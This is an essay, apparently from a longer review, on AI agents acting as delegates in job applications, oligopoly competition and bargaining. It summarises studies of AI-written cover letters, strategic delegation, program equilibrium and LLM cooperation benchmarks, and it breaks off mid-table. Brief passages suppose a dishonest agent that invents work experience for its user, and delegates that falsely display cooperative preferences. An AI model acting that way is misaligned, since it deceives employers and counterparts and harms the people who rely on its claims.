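Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for small online jobs, added a button in April 2023 that writes a cover letter for a given job. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who did. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares how results changed for workers with and without access, using 2.4 million applications from 18,248 workers. It measures how closely a letter was tailored to a job by how much the important words in the letter overlapped with those in the job post.

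Access to the tool increased tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it increased tailoring by 1.31. Workers who had previously written the most generic letters improved most. Access also seemed to raise the chance that an employer would contact a worker by 5.2 percent (0.38 percentage points), but this estimate did not hold up when Cui and colleagues relaxed their assumptions about how the two groups would otherwise have changed.

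Across the market, the link between tailoring a letter and hearing back from an employer weakened by 52 percent after the tool appeared. It weakened by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for other letters. Workers who kept writing their own tailored letters therefore benefited less from them, which is consistent with a positional externality. However, some of the letters written without the tool may have been written with ChatGPT, and the comparison is between the periods before and after the tool appeared, so the tool may not account for the whole decline.

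Employers gave more weight to workers' past record on the site, and the link between that record and hearing back became 22 percent stronger. This helps established workers and may shut out newcomers. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why employers might do this even if they cared about applicants' costs. As applicants with similar records come to differ more in how well they can manipulate what they report, the best hiring rule for society comes closer to ignoring the reports altogether. Qian and Yu propose hiring people with strong records directly and keeping a separate route for some others to qualify by their reports.

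Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, followed the same website for longer, studying about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using a language model to score how well each application addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as asking for $26 less, but by 2024 it helped only as much as asking for about $15 less.

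| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | About 12 | About 17 |
| Chance of success per application (before = 1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| Share of jobs filled (before = 1) | 1 | 0.97 |
| Average minutes spent per application | 1.47 | 1.08 |

As in the Tullock contest, the volume of applications doubled and the number of prizes hardly changed. Applicants did not save time overall. If these averages are representative, applicants together spent a little over 40 minutes on each job before ChatGPT and nearly 70 afterwards, though the time records cover only some applications. Language models may not have caused all of the increase in applications, because the sample also had 46 percent more workers and 17 percent fewer jobs in the later period. Cui and colleagues found no large jump in applications in the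 months after the letter-writing tool appeared, perhaps because the website limits how many each worker can send.

Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written applications to isolate the effect of losing them as evidence of ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Workers as a group lost 4 percent of their gains from the market, while employers gained slightly because wages fell. The combined loss was only 1 percent, so most of the effect was on who got the work.

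An applicant may also gain nothing from an agent. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) found that letters written with a language model were better but did not lead to more interview invitations. In the main experiment, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, and a random half could use ChatGPT 3.5. Recruiters who didn't know about the experiment rated the letters of students with access more than 0.2 standard deviations higher. But the improvement was mostly in standard passages such as introductions, and recruiters cared more about motivation and clarity. ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, and a current model might do better on both.

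In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters assess some of the same letters. The recruiters did no better than chance at identifying which applicants had used ChatGPT. When the experimenters told them who had, the recruiters rated the best letters higher if the applicant had written them without help. If employers could verify that an applicant had written a letter without help, good writers would therefore have a reason not to use an agent.

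Outside these experiments, recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described a loop in which applicants use AI to send more and better-matched applications, and recruiters then use AI to filter them. Some had become suspicious of résumés that matched the job description too exactly. Automated filters reduce the work of reading applications but can give applicants new ways to get ahead. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference is unrelated to the quality of the candidate. If so, applicants would have to consider which model the employer uses, and the employer would learn nothing about them from whether they chose the right one.

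### More capable or less scrupulous

The writing tools in these studies made tailored applications easier to produce. They gave applicants a greater capability, which can be used without saying anything false. A less scrupulous agent might invent work experience or apply for hundreds of jobs its user would never accept.

In the Tullock contest, an agent whose lies make each unit of effort look like two produces the same odds and net gains as an agent that halves the cost of effort. The expected penalty for getting caught takes the place of the fee. If that penalty is 5, both rivals would choose dishonest agents and get 20 each, unless they disliked lying enough to forgo the gain.

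A truthful letter still tells the employer what the applicant has done, even if it took little effort to write, and it may include a relevant project that a qualified applicant would otherwise have left out. An invented project, by contrast, can get the wrong person hired. It also carries a risk for the applicant that good phrasing doesn't, since the employer can check references or leave a bad review.

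The studies of cover letters support part of the unraveling argument. They show that people quickly adopt agents that seem likely to give them an advantage, and that this can reduce the value of other people's honest effort. But the studies did not compare honest agents with dishonest ones, so they do not show whether applicants would switch to an agent that lies for them, or whether switching would help them.

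### Better matches

In the Tullock contest, the prize is worth the same whoever wins it. Jobs are often different, because a worker who suits the job produces more and may enjoy the work more. If a good match is worth 40 more than a bad one, two agents that cost 5 each pay for themselves if they raise the chance of a good match by 25 percentage points.

Some evidence suggests that help with applications can do this, or at least do no harm. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, in which software that corrected job seekers' writing increased hiring without making employers less satisfied. Correcting errors can make an applicant's real qualifications easier to see. On Freelancer.com, the letter-writing tool had no visible effect on the share of jobs that workers completed, though employers there could also judge workers by their reviews, which first-time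 job seekers don't have.

Employers' agents may improve matching too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a trial by Jabarian and Henkel that randomly assigned about 67,000 job applications to different interview arrangements. Interviews by an AI voice agent led to 12 percent more job offers than interviews by humans, and 18 percent more people started work and stayed at least a month. Humans still made the hiring decisions. The trial covered one recruitment firm and one type of job, and the agent had no reason to favour any applicant.

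An applicant's agent has a reason to improve the matching of applicants to jobs only when its user benefits. It might advise against applying for an unsuitable job if the application would take the user an hour. But if applying takes none of the user's time or money, the agent serves its user best by applying even when the chance of getting the job is only 1 percent.

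## When rivals can see which delegate was chosen

In most of the examples so far, a principal's choice of delegate did not change how other people's delegates behaved. Employers on Freelancer.com, for instance, could not see which applicants had used the letter-writing tool, so they could not treat those applicants differently. If rivals can see a delegate and adjust to it, an aggressive delegate may make them give way or provoke them to fight back.

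Economists call the deliberate use of this effect strategic delegation. *Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) traces it to a 1960 remark by Schelling about publicly giving authority to a military commander whose motives the enemy knows. The enemy may doubt that a government would carry out a threat that would also hurt its own side, but believe that this commander would. John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms in 1985, and two papers developed it further in 1987. In these models, owners are the principals and managers are their delegates.

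### Two firms that choose how much to sell

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), each owner first decides how to pay a manager. The managers then learn each other's pay schemes and choose how much to produce. The owners care only about profit, but they can reward their managers for sales as well as profit.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 10 minus the total number sold. A manager who maximises profit sells (10 − *q*)/2 units when the rival sells *q*. If both managers do this, each sells 3.33 units at 3.33 above cost, for a profit of 11.1.

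Now suppose the first owner adds a bonus of *t* for every unit sold, as in Vickers's version. The bonus costs the owner nothing, because the manager's fixed salary can fall by the same amount. But it makes the manager willing to sell *t*/2 more units at any given level of rival output. The rival's manager knows this and sells less to limit the fall in price. The first firm ends up selling (10 + 2*t*)/3 units and the second (10 − *t*)/3, and the first owner earns (10 + 2*t*)(10 − *t*)/9. This profit is highest when *t* is 2.5. The first owner then earns 12.5 and the second 6.25, the same as if the first firm had committed to its output before the second chose its own.

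The second owner can do the same. If both pay bonuses, each owner's best bonus is (10 − *t*)/4, where *t* is now the bonus the rival pays, so both settle on 2. Neither manager then gives way as the rival owner hoped, and each owner earns 8.

| Managers' pay per unit sold | Units sold | Price above cost | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay a fine of 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 and 12.5 |
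| No bonus or fine | 3.33 and 3.33 | 3.33 | 11.1 and 11.1 |
| First gets a bonus of 2.5 | 5 and 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 and 6.25 |
| Both get a bonus of 2 | 4 and 4 | 2 | 8 and 8 |

An owner earns more by paying a bonus of 2 than by paying none, as long as the rival's bonus is below 6. Both owners therefore have reason to pay it, although both would earn more if neither did. Economists have proved that the unraveling argument holds in this model.

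The managers who receive no bonus are already self-serving delegates, because they ignore what the rival loses. Cooperative delegates would be managers who sold less, for example because they paid a fine of 2.5 for each unit sold. An owner who dropped the fine while the rival kept it would earn 17.4 instead of 12.5, and the rival's profit would fall to 6.9. Competition thus lowers each owner's profit from 12.5 to 11.1, and it falls further, to 8, when rivals can see how the managers are paid. The process stops before the price falls to cost, and buyers gain throughout.

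Fershtman and Judd also prove that the incentive to reward sales disappears as the number of firms grows. With ten firms in the same market, the bonus would be about 0.9 instead of 2. But margins would already be so thin that even this smaller bonus would remove 88 percent of each firm's profit.

### Two firms that choose their prices

The result reverses if the firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. Suppose each firm sells 20 − 3*p* + 2*r* units, where *p* is its own price above cost and *r* is its rival's. A manager who maximises profit sets *p* to (20 + 2*r*)/6. If both firms have such managers, each firm charges 5 above cost, sells 15 units and earns its owner 75.

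An owner can make a manager less aggressive by taking 1.33 from the manager's pay for every unit sold. The manager then sets a higher price, and the rival's manager, facing less competition, does the same. If only one owner does this, that owner earns 76.2 and the rival 82.7. If both do, prices rise to 6 and each earns 84.

The softer manager is the dominant choice, since 76.2 is more than 75 and 84 is more than 82.7. Neither owner has to trust the other or sign an agreement, but the gain comes at buyers' expense. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) describes the same contrast, in which choosing managers' incentives moves firms that compete on quantity towards perfect competition and firms that compete on price towards collusion.

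### Retreating and matching

Whether an owner wants an aggressive or a gentle manager depends on how the rival responds to aggression. In the quantity example, when one firm sells an additional unit, the other's most profitable response is to sell half a unit less. In the price example, when one firm cuts its price, the other does best to cut its own by a third as much. Economists call the quantities strategic substitutes and the prices strategic complements. An owner wants an aggressive manager if the rival will retreat, but a gentle one if the rival will respond in kind, because the rival will then be gentler too.

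Fershtman and Judd expect the same rule to hold for other decisions. For instance, if heavy advertising makes rivals advertise less, owners will reward their managers for advertising. If one firm sets a price and the other sets a quantity, the first may want an aggressive manager and the second a gentle one.

The rule can also apply to AI delegates. On a rate-limited service, a visibly greedy assistant benefits its principal if other assistants back off when they notice a heavy user, but brings its principal more congestion if they respond by sending more requests. When bargaining is a game of chicken, a flexible delegate may give way to one it knows will never concede, so each principal has reason to commit to a stubborn delegate first.

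Visibility also helps in an assurance game if one principal can choose first. In the earlier example, where two cooperative delegates earn their principals 4 each, the second principal sees a cooperative delegate and gets 4 by choosing one too, but only 3 by exploiting it. The first principal can therefore choose a cooperative delegate safely, as long as the delegate can't be swapped afterwards.

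### Delegates that do not give way

In the quantity example, an aggressive manager is useful only because the rival's manager responds by selling less. If the rival's manager had orders to sell exactly 3.33 units whatever happened, the first owner's best choice would be to sell 3.33 as well, and both would earn 11.1. Fershtman and Judd show that such orders would be an equilibrium if the owners knew demand in advance. In practice, owners usually want managers to respond to changes in demand, and a manager who can do that can also respond to a rival.

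In Ritz's model, owners do less damage with an intermediate arrangement, rewarding managers for market share instead of sales. These managers are also aggressive, but they retreat less when a rival expands, so the rival's owner gains less from making its own manager aggressive. With the numbers used here, each owner would earn about 8.8 instead of 8. The owners are still in a prisoner's dilemma, but a milder one. How an AI delegate responds to pushy counterparts may therefore matter as much as how pushy it is.

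Some evidence suggests that firms do pay managers this way. Ritz quotes reports from 2004 in which General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch listed market share among the factors that determined executives' pay. In June 2005, General Motors was offering average discounts of $7,032 per vehicle, while several car makers earned little or no operating profit. Ritz admits that his evidence is selective. It also doesn't show that the firms chose these incentives to influence their rivals. A board might instead reward market share because it expects a larger firm to be more profitable later.

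### When the choice is hidden

An aggressive manager makes less money for the owner if the rival does not know about the bonus. Suppose the rival's manager expects an ordinary competitor and sells 3.33 units. A manager with a bonus of 2.5 then sells 4.58, which lowers the price without making the rival sell less. The owner earns 9.5 instead of 11.1. In the price example, if only one manager is soft and the rival keeps its price at 5, the soft manager's owner also earns less, 73.7 instead of 75.

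When the choice is hidden, both owners therefore go back to choosing managers who simply maximise profit. This removes the extra aggression in the quantity example, but also the restraint in the price example. A principal who wants the most from a hidden delegate should choose one that takes what it can, given what the others are expected to do, which is the original dominance argument.

Announcing a contract does not prevent this if the owner can change it in secret. After announcing the bonus of 2.5 and seeing the rival prepare to sell only 2.5 units, the owner would earn 14.1 by telling the manager to sell 3.75 units instead of 5. A rival who foresaw this would not cut back in the first place. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies public contracts that the parties can always renegotiate in secret. In its model, whether the announcement still has an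 effect depends on how the agents respond to each other and on how each agent's actions affect the opposing principal.

This may be a bigger problem for AI delegates than for managers. Fershtman and Judd assume that contracts last a long time, so managers would eventually learn what their rivals' contracts contained even if they could not read them. A user can change a delegate's settings within seconds, so its past behaviour is weaker evidence of what it will do next, unless the settings are fixed or counterparts can inspect them at the time of the deal.

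Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, gives exact conditions under which hidden contracts cannot work as commitments, meaning that they do not change which outcomes are Nash equilibria. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as motivation and risk sharing, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically do not hold, and that terms meant only to address motivation or risk can then commit the agent as a side effect. For example, an owner may have to pay a salesperson by commission because nobody can monitor their effort. A rival who understands this can expect aggressive selling without seeing the contract. Similarly, people may correctly guess how a stranger's AI delegate will behave if they know its default settings and know that few users change them.

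According to *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997), hidden delegation can also be useful in other situations, depending on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions, whether the game can be repeated, and how likely others are to observe the arrangement. The chance of being observed matters in the quantity example too. If a rival who doesn't see the bonus assumes there is none, a bonus of 2.5 is worthwhile only when the rival has at least a 53 percent chance of seeing it. For any chance above zero, a small enough bonus is worthwhile, because the loss when it stays hidden is tiny.

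Economists disagree about how clearly rivals need to see which delegate was chosen. Ritz reports a 1995 result by Kyle Bagwell that if there is even a tiny chance of misreading a rival's move, the only equilibrium is the ordinary outcome without commitment. Later work found that this depends on the type of error. In experiments by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, Bagwell's prediction held for inexperienced players when errors were common, but failed for experienced players even when errors were fairly common. Ritz concludes that hidden contracts are a less serious problem for the theory than Katz's result suggests, but that the parties' inability to renegotiate remains crucial.

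### Which preferences survive

Research on the evolution of preferences has a parallel result. In these models, people act on their preferences, which may include altruism or spite, but the preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring, such as money or offspring. A market for delegates works similarly if principals copy whichever delegates earn the most.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, people who always cooperate disappear if nobody can tell the types apart, because they always earn less than defectors. More generally, a hidden type that gives up material payoff gets nothing in return, because others treat it the same as everyone else. Selection therefore favours types that act to maximise their material payoff, given how others behave. Their motives need not be selfish, as long as they act as a selfish type would.

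Now suppose everyone can see everyone else's type, and some people cooperate only with their own type. If these cooperators make up a share *x* of the population, they earn 3*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 2*x*, while defectors earn 1, so the cooperators have an advantage however few they are. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that if people can see each other's preferences, or are likely enough to, only efficient outcomes are stable. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019), which reports this result, defines an efficient outcome as one with the largest total material payoff.

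The result for hidden types assumes that the population is large, that its members meet at random, and that types that earn more spread. Heller and Mohlin list several exceptions. If similar types meet more often than chance would predict, altruism can survive even when nobody can see it. In a small population, spite can survive, because harming others improves one's relative position. Other preferences can survive if people keep mistaken beliefs about situations they rarely encounter, or if selection does not strictly follow payoffs. Delegates in a specialised market with a few large principals may therefore not meet these conditions.

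The result for visible types seems to conflict with the quantity example, where visibility made both owners worse off, but the two cases allow different delegates. Fershtman and Judd's owners could only reward or penalise profits and sales, so they could not hire a manager who would hold back against another restrained manager and compete hard against anyone else. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show that contracts known to everyone can support any outcome that could not be improved for one player without hurting another. This is why contracts and programs that bind an agent to cooperate could matter so much.

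Mimics are the main threat to cooperation among visible types. A delegate that looks like one of the conditional cooperators but defects earns 5 when it meets a real one. Heller and Mohlin therefore let the ability to deceive evolve too. More sophisticated players have some chance of misleading less sophisticated ones about their preferences and intentions, but sophistication lowers their own payoff. In a broad class of games, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from departing from it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. To calculate that cost, they divide the extra payoff a more sophisticated type gives up by its chance of deceiving the least sophisticated players, using whichever type gives the lowest ratio.

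In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator. If the only type able to deceive loses an extra 0.5 per game and succeeds a fifth of the time, it loses 2.5 per successful deception, which is more than it gains, so cooperation is stable. If it succeeds half the time, it loses only 1 per success, and cooperation is not stable. Showing people which delegate they face therefore protects cooperation only if false displays greatly reduce the deceiver's payoff or usually fail.

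### Delegates that matter without being used

In the quantity example, both owners would be better off if nobody could hire an aggressive manager. A new option can also do harm when nobody takes it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) calls one form of this the Poisoned Apple effect. In the paper's setting, two principals, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to act for them. A regulator knows which models are available and sets the rules of the interaction to make the outcome as fair or as efficient as possible. When a new model comes out, the regulator may change the rules because of how the principals would use it under the old ones.

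In one example, Alice and Bob's delegates bargain over how to divide a sum of money. They can exchange messages and have 12 rounds to agree, and neither side knows the other's cost of delay. Of the four models available, Alice does best with Llama 3.3 70B and Bob with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.000. Then Gemini 1.5 Pro becomes available to both. If the rules stayed the same, Alice would switch to it and get 0.51, Bob would get 0.40, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator changes the rules so that each side knows the other's cost of delay, which raises fairness to 0.990. Neither Alice nor Bob then uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Alice gets 0.52 and Bob only 0.46.

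Shapira and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an existing benchmark of bargaining, trading and persuasion games, which contains 587,000 decisions by 13 language models. They used the recorded payoffs, without running the models again, to calculate the effect of releasing each model into different sets of available models, in more than 50,000 comparisons. Many releases helped one principal and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of these cases, depending on the game and the regulator's goal, the rules changed and neither principal ended up using the new model. After 43 to 53 percent of releases, the old rules were no longer the best for the regulator's goal.

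These figures show what could happen under the model's assumptions, not how often it happens in real markets. The regulator can predict the outcome under every set of rules and change the rules after each release, which real regulators can rarely do. The AI models also date from early 2025 or before, and each interaction involves only two principals. But the example does show that judging a market only by the delegates in use can miss the effects of a release. No one uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, yet its release lowered Bob's payoff by 0.04.

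Banning models can make the effect more common. When the regulator could also ban one model, the share of opposing shifts that fitted the pattern rose from 25.0 to 40.6 percent in bargaining with fairness as the goal, and from 18.3 to 35.7 percent in persuasion with efficiency as the goal. With enough bans available, the share fell again. Shapira and colleagues explain that the regulator chooses the rules and the bans together, so a release can change both. The regulator's best response may be to ban an older model and leave the new one available.

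## Delegates that are bound to cooperate

A principal can gain by giving up the option to exploit others, provided the others can see this and cooperate in return. Fershtman and colleagues show that contracts known to everyone can make an efficient outcome the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only Nash equilibrium in which nobody relies on a threat they would not want to carry out.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, illustrate the idea with a divorce. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, hire a flexible one, or do without. A tough lawyer is aggressive with everyone, while a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's type. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a spouse gets:

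| Own choice | Other hires a flexible lawyer | Other hires a tough lawyer | Other has no lawyer, cooperates | Other has no lawyer, is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| No lawyer, cooperate | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No lawyer, be aggressive | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The flexible lawyer never does worse than the alternatives, and does better than all of them if the other spouse hires one too. Both spouses hiring tough lawyers is still an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But a spouse who switches alone to the flexible lawyer loses nothing either, whereas in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma the first person to cooperate has their payoff drop from 1 to 0. The flexible lawyer still takes full advantage of a cooperative spouse who has no lawyer.

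Kalai and colleagues prove that, in two-player games generally, players with a rich enough set of voluntary commitments can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. They stress that this shows what is mathematically possible, and that the commitments in their proof may not be natural in real life. Some commitments are also incompatible. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both.

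Conditional commitments can also harm outsiders. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research on shops that promise to match any competitor's price. This promise can make charging the monopoly price the dominant strategy for every shop, even though it sounds good for customers.

### Programs that read each other

Software can make this kind of commitment without a lawyer's reputation, because another program can read its code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before it acts. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in a paper also called *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard. They give a rule for the prisoner's dilemma in which a program cooperates if the other program is the same as itself and defects otherwise.

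If both players submit this program, each copy compares the two texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so both players get 3. Suppose one player instead submits a program that always defects. The texts now differ, so the other player's program defects too, and the player who changed programs gets 1. The original program defects against everything except an exact copy, so no other change would earn that player more than 1, and neither player has a reason to deviate. They can cooperate even though they meet only once, and they need not trust each other.

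Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, considers programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves too fragile for practical use. An extra space in one copy would make both defect. Programs could instead predict each other's behaviour by running each other's code, but if each waits for the other's result, they may never finish. Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it.

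Suppose that probability is 10 percent. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after ten steps on average, and both cooperate. Against one of these programs, a program that always defects would get cooperation only 10 percent of the time. Its average payoff would be 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, much less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

### A moral AI and the people who want it

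The flexible lawyer and these programs can all defect against some counterparts. Ao and Wu study a stricter constraint. In their model, people meet in random pairs, and each chooses between a "moral AI" that can only cooperate and an unconstrained AI that leaves the decision to its user. Each person sees which AI the other chose, but not what the other wants.

The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 from mutual cooperation, which makes it worth 6 to them.

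Without AI, conditional cooperators do at least as well by cooperating as by defecting if the other person is at least 50 percent likely to cooperate, as in the first assurance game above. Selfish people always defect, so cooperation requires conditional cooperators to make up at least half the population. Below that share, even conditional cooperators defect, and everyone gets a payoff of 1.

The moral AI lowers this threshold. When a conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI sees that the other side has a moral AI, they can safely cooperate, and they prefer to, since cooperating gives them 6 and defecting gives them 5. If conditional cooperators make up a share *x* of the population, the first of them to adopt the moral AI gets 6*x* instead of 1, so adopting it is worthwhile once *x* exceeds one sixth.

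Not all conditional cooperators adopt it, because those with unconstrained AIs also get 6 whenever they meet an adopter. The more people adopt, the less an additional adopter gains. When conditional cooperators make up 40 percent of the population, 70 percent of them adopt, and each then gets an average of 2.4 with either AI.

The first adopter would also earn more money. With a 40 percent share, she would earn 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 instead of 1, so even a selfish person would gain by adopting if nobody else had. But once many conditional cooperators have adopted, a selfish person earns more by keeping an unconstrained AI and taking 5 from each adopter. The table shows average earnings, excluding the additional 3 that conditional cooperators get from mutual cooperation.

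| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them with a moral AI | Their average earnings | Selfish people's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ao and Wu then assume that preferences slowly spread if they bring higher earnings. Conditional cooperators become rarer, which reduces demand for the moral AI. Once their share falls to one sixth, nobody uses it, so everyone defects and earns 1. If the moral AI had never existed, everyone would have earned 1 from the start, but the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 percent.

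Hendrycks expects constrained agents to lose because they have fewer options. In Ao and Wu's model, fewer options make the moral AI attractive, but it disappears because the people who want it become rarer.

This decline depends on the moral AI cooperating with everyone. If it cooperated only with its own kind, as the flexible lawyer does, selfish people could not exploit its users. Selfish people could earn 3 by adopting it themselves, and conditional cooperators would then earn just as much, so competition would not drive them out. A provider might still prefer the unconditional version, especially if defecting meant lying or breaking a contract, because it may not want its product to do that to anyone.

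### Hidden constraints, faulty constraints and refusal

If others can see which AI a person uses only half the time, the threshold for adoption rises from one sixth to one third. The moral AI still exposes its user to exploitation in every encounter, but it encourages others to cooperate in only half of them. If conditional cooperators make up 40 percent of the population, one third of them would adopt it, instead of 70 percent. Their share would also stop declining sooner, at one third. Poor visibility reduces cooperation at first but leaves more people who would like to cooperate. With these payoffs, Ao and Wu's result holds only if people see the other's AI more than a third of the time.

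Some of the necessary disclosure already exists. Ao and Wu note that Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to provide a card with details such as its provider, version and capabilities. But the card does not certify what the agent will refuse to do.

A constraint that occasionally fails has the opposite effect. Suppose the moral AI leaves its user free to defect one time in five, and others know this but cannot tell when it happens. Conditional cooperators still cooperate when they see the moral AI, because an 80 percent chance of cooperation is enough for them. The moral AI's users sometimes avoid being exploited. The threshold for adoption falls from one sixth to one seventh, so the moral AI stays in use longer and the share of conditional cooperators falls further before the decline stops.

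Exploitation can end altogether if people may refuse to deal. Suppose each side gets 2 if either refuses. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who has not. Each person earns 3, and someone who switched to an unconstrained AI would get only 2. Conditional cooperators and selfish people earn the same, so neither group displaces the other.

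The right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome. If the payoffs are the same and 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators, there is another equilibrium in which only a quarter of the conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI and no selfish person does. Selfish people then earn 2.3, while no conditional cooperator earns more than 2.1. The better equilibrium requires people to expect anyone with an unconstrained AI to defect, and to refuse those deals. In a market that started with few moral AIs, people would have to develop that expectation, and the model does not cover how they would.

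### Would people's preferences really change?

The moral AI disappears only because preferences slowly change. If the share of conditional cooperators stayed at 40 percent, 70 percent of them would keep using it indefinitely. Selfish people would continue to exploit these users, but that alone would not lead them to give it up.

Conditional cooperators also have no clear reason to want to become selfish. They earn less money, but they value mutual cooperation for its own sake. Counting that value, they average 2.4 in the 40 percent case, compared with 2.12 for selfish people. Their share falls only if preferences spread according to earnings, even when the preferences that earn more leave people less satisfied. Ao and Wu take this assumption from well-established research on the evolution of preferences, but they present no evidence that it holds for users of AI.

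Among households, such a change could take generations, because deals made through AI agents are only one of many influences on how cooperative people become, while AI products change within months. The assumption is more plausible for firms. A firm that earns less than its rivals may shrink, and its owners may replace a manager who cares about fair dealing. Something like the decline Ao and Wu describe could then happen within a few years without any individual becoming more selfish.

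### Selfish language models under different rules

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for language models. They told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a Traveler's Dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return.

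Under repetition, players kept the same partners and had an 80 percent chance of another round. Under reputation, they met new partners each round and saw records of how those partners had behaved before. In one version, the records also showed how the partners' own earlier partners had behaved.

Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party with a publicly known plan. For example, a mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate to it and, if only one does, defect for that player. Such a mediator works like the flexible lawyer.

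Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on their actions. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 3, cooperating yields 3 whatever the other player does. Defecting yields 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so cooperation becomes the dominant choice.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after simulated users moved towards the models that earned more.

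| Rules | Average over all combinations of models | After users moved to higher-earning models |
|---|---|---|
| Game played once, no mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition between models reduced cooperation when the game had no mechanism to support it, but increased cooperation when the game was repeated or had a mediator or contracts. Some of the increase came from users abandoning models that played badly. GPT-4o, for instance, sometimes identified handing its decision to the mediator as the best choice but acted at random to "stay unpredictable".

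The experiment shows that self-serving delegates can cooperate when the rules make cooperation profitable. A principal who knew such rules applied would have much less reason to care whether it hired a cooperative or a self-serving delegate. The experiment does not show that cooperative delegates would win customers from self-serving ones, because all the models had the same selfish instruction.

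Tewolde and colleagues also prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium. Those that depend on further rounds need the chance of another round to be high enough. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so theory alone could not have predicted the poor results for reputation. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record, which defeats the purpose of building a good record.

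The researchers ran each combination only three times, so the overall averages are more reliable than any single match. The mediators always followed their plans, and the contract payments were automatic. Real principals would have to pay for enforcement and might disagree about whether someone had broken the agreement.

### What a contract cannot cover

A contract can reward or punish only what someone can check. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose agents develop software together. A contract can require both agents to contribute, but it cannot enforce high effort if nobody can tell it from low effort.

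Huang and colleagues prove that selfish agents will fall short of the best joint result whenever a contract must treat different situations alike and, in some of those situations, the best result is not an equilibrium for selfish agents. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the practical question is how often the assumptions hold. Huang and colleagues propose prosocial agents, which give weight to everyone's total payoff as well as their own.

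They tested the idea with five language models in a prisoner's dilemma with an additional choice between high and low effort, which the contract could not cover. Some models received an instruction to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's total, and some neither. These are average efficiency scores, where 100 is the best joint result:

| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
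|---|---|---|---|
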